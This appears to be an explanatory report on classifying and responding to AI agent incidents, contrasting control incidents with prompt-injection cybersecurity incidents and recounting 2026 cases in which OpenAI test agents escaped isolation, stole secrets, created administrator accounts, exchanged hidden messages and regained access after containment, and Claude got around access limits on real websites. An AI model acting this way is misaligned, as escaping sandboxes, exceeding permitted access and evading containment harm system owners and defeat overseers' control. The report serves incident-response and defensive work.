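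The document defines an SI control incident as one in which agents take significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the limits their operator set. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. According to a footnote, actions resulting from prompt injection count as instructed, so the agencies do not treat them as the primary cause of a control incident. A manipulated agent therefore usually falls outside the definition.

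It can still be a cybersecurity incident. NIST, NSA and CISA quote the existing US definition, which covers events that jeopardise information or systems without lawful authority, as well as violations of security policy. Applied to cases like those in earlier sections, the two definitions give these results:

| What happened | SI control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|
| Text in a support ticket makes the agent open a port | No, because an adversary directed it | Yes |
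| A malicious employee gets the agent to delete firewall logs | No, because an adversary directed it | Yes |
| False data convince the agent that a healthy server is compromised, and it isolates the server | Unclear, because the attacker deceived the agent but gave it no instruction | Yes |
| With no attacker involved, the agent gets around a network restriction to finish its task | Yes, if the action is significant | Yes, if it breaks security policy |

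In the third row, the definition's wording does not settle whether an attacker who plants false data has "directed" the action that follows.

Classifying the incident also depends on its cause, which responders may not know for days. When an agent opens an unexpected port, the first alert looks the same whether someone planted text to manipulate the agent or the model acted unprompted. The organisation should therefore contain the agent first and record the cause as unknown. It can classify the incident once investigators have traced the agent's inputs.

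How a company classifies an incident affects whom it notifies. The October practices on notifying the government concern control incidents, so a company whose agent followed a planted instruction should report the incident under its existing cybersecurity rules and contracts. If the company counts only control incidents, the count will omit its manipulated agents. The company can avoid this by recording separately whether an attacker was involved and which limits the agent broke. These records would also help the model's supplier, which may need to know about both kinds of failure.

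Other US documents define incidents more broadly. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which announces a report on a May 2026 workshop, counts cyberattacks on AI systems as SI incidents, along with misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. According to Nelson's *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the working definition that NIST shares with CISA covers an AI system that is the victim or target of an attack. An earlier definition, from a CISA exercise described by SecurityWeek, required a disruption to the AI system's behaviour that needed intervention. That could exclude an agent that opens one port for an attacker and otherwise works normally.

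NIST's list of future work includes updating its incident response guidelines and clarifying what developers, deployers and users are each responsible for. A company that rents its model should settle these responsibilities in its contract now, because it may need the supplier's records or help during an incident.

### Public cases of manipulated agents

There is little public evidence of how operators contain a manipulated AI administrator and restore service. None of the 36 cases that Schneier and colleagues collected up to January 2026 involved an AI administrator, and the collection does not show whether attackers have manipulated one since.

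Pasquini and colleagues demonstrated attacks on test deployments of operations agents, and He and colleagues on six coding-agent products, both of which are closer to administrative work. These demonstrations can show that an attack works, but not how long a real victim took to detect one or what the repairs cost.

CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the agency had responded to many US incidents in which intruders used AI agents to automate parts of their attacks. The victims included federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. The intruders brought their own agents, so these incidents do not show how often outsiders manipulate a victim's own agent.

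Two cases from 2026 that involved no attacker are much better documented. In both, agents went beyond what their operators intended, and the operators had to take many of the same steps.

### OpenAI's July 2026 test

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an internal test of its models' hacking abilities, run with reduced safeguards. The agents were supposed to stay isolated from the internet, but they got out, compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for answers to the test.

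The technical report by OpenAI shows how the response unfolded:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity | Staff traced it to a test and advised that stopping the test was not required |
| 4–5 July | An internal software service failed, and responders found that someone had gained administrator access to it | OpenAI took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials |
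| 7–8 July | Testing resumed, and the agents soon regained internet access | None until 19 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, without knowing whose model was responsible |
| 19 July | A new alert flagged unusual account activity | OpenAI began stopping the tests |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion | It informed Hugging Face and then the public |

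The response on 5 July followed a sensible order, but two days later OpenAI let the agents resume after blocking the route they were known to have used, and they found another. The leaders of the response also did not yet realise that the agents had been leaving messages for one another, although an internal team had seen some of this in May.

On 19 July, about five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempts to stop the tests. In that time, agents read 956 secrets from a credential store and gained administrator control of a group of OpenAI's servers. An agent making 30 changes a minute would make about 10,000 in the same period.

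The agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face production machines and took production credentials, limited internal data and four private code repositories. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data or products. Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials and found no sign that anyone had altered public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

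Hugging Face's investigators wanted a language model to help analyse the intrusion, but commercial providers' safeguards could not distinguish them from attackers. They therefore ran an open-weight model on their own hardware and reconstructed about 17,600 recorded events without sending stolen credentials to another company. A security team should check before an incident that its analysis model will accept logs of an attack.

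Besides revoking credentials, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created, disabled 311 repositories that agents had used to exchange messages, and began rebuilding an entire group of servers with its database and storage. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model had found key material left over from the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI also found one more running version of the main model's family on 29 July, six days after it had reported all of them shut down.

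No outside attacker was involved, and the cause lay mainly in how the models pursued their tasks. OpenAI therefore stopped training and running the model most responsible and locked away its weights, the numbers that define it. It may still be useful to compare the agents' messages to planted text, because OpenAI found that agents did not consistently distrust goals that other agents passed to them. The recovery plan should include clearing such messages even when no outsider wrote them.

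The case is weaker evidence of how often deployed agents will misbehave because, as the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) notes, OpenAI had deliberately left off safeguards that normally restrict this activity. OpenAI later measured how readily a model would compromise infrastructure during the same test, and found that adding the instructions and surrounding software of its public product could reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold. The slow response is easier to generalise from, since any organisation can misread an early alert. OpenAI is now defining which behaviour requires escalation and who may pause activity, isolate systems and approve their restoration.

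### Anthropic's October 2026 report

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions by Claude on real websites, some run by US federal, state or local agencies. Claude sometimes ran commands on a server or submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, and sometimes got around limits on the data or web pages it could reach. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the four incidents it had found earlier.

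The company notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House. It withheld the organisations' names, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

Submitting a form is normal for an agent that uses the web, so an alert based on unusual behaviour may miss a form that the agent should not have sent. A rule that holds sensitive forms for approval would let a person stop one before it goes out.
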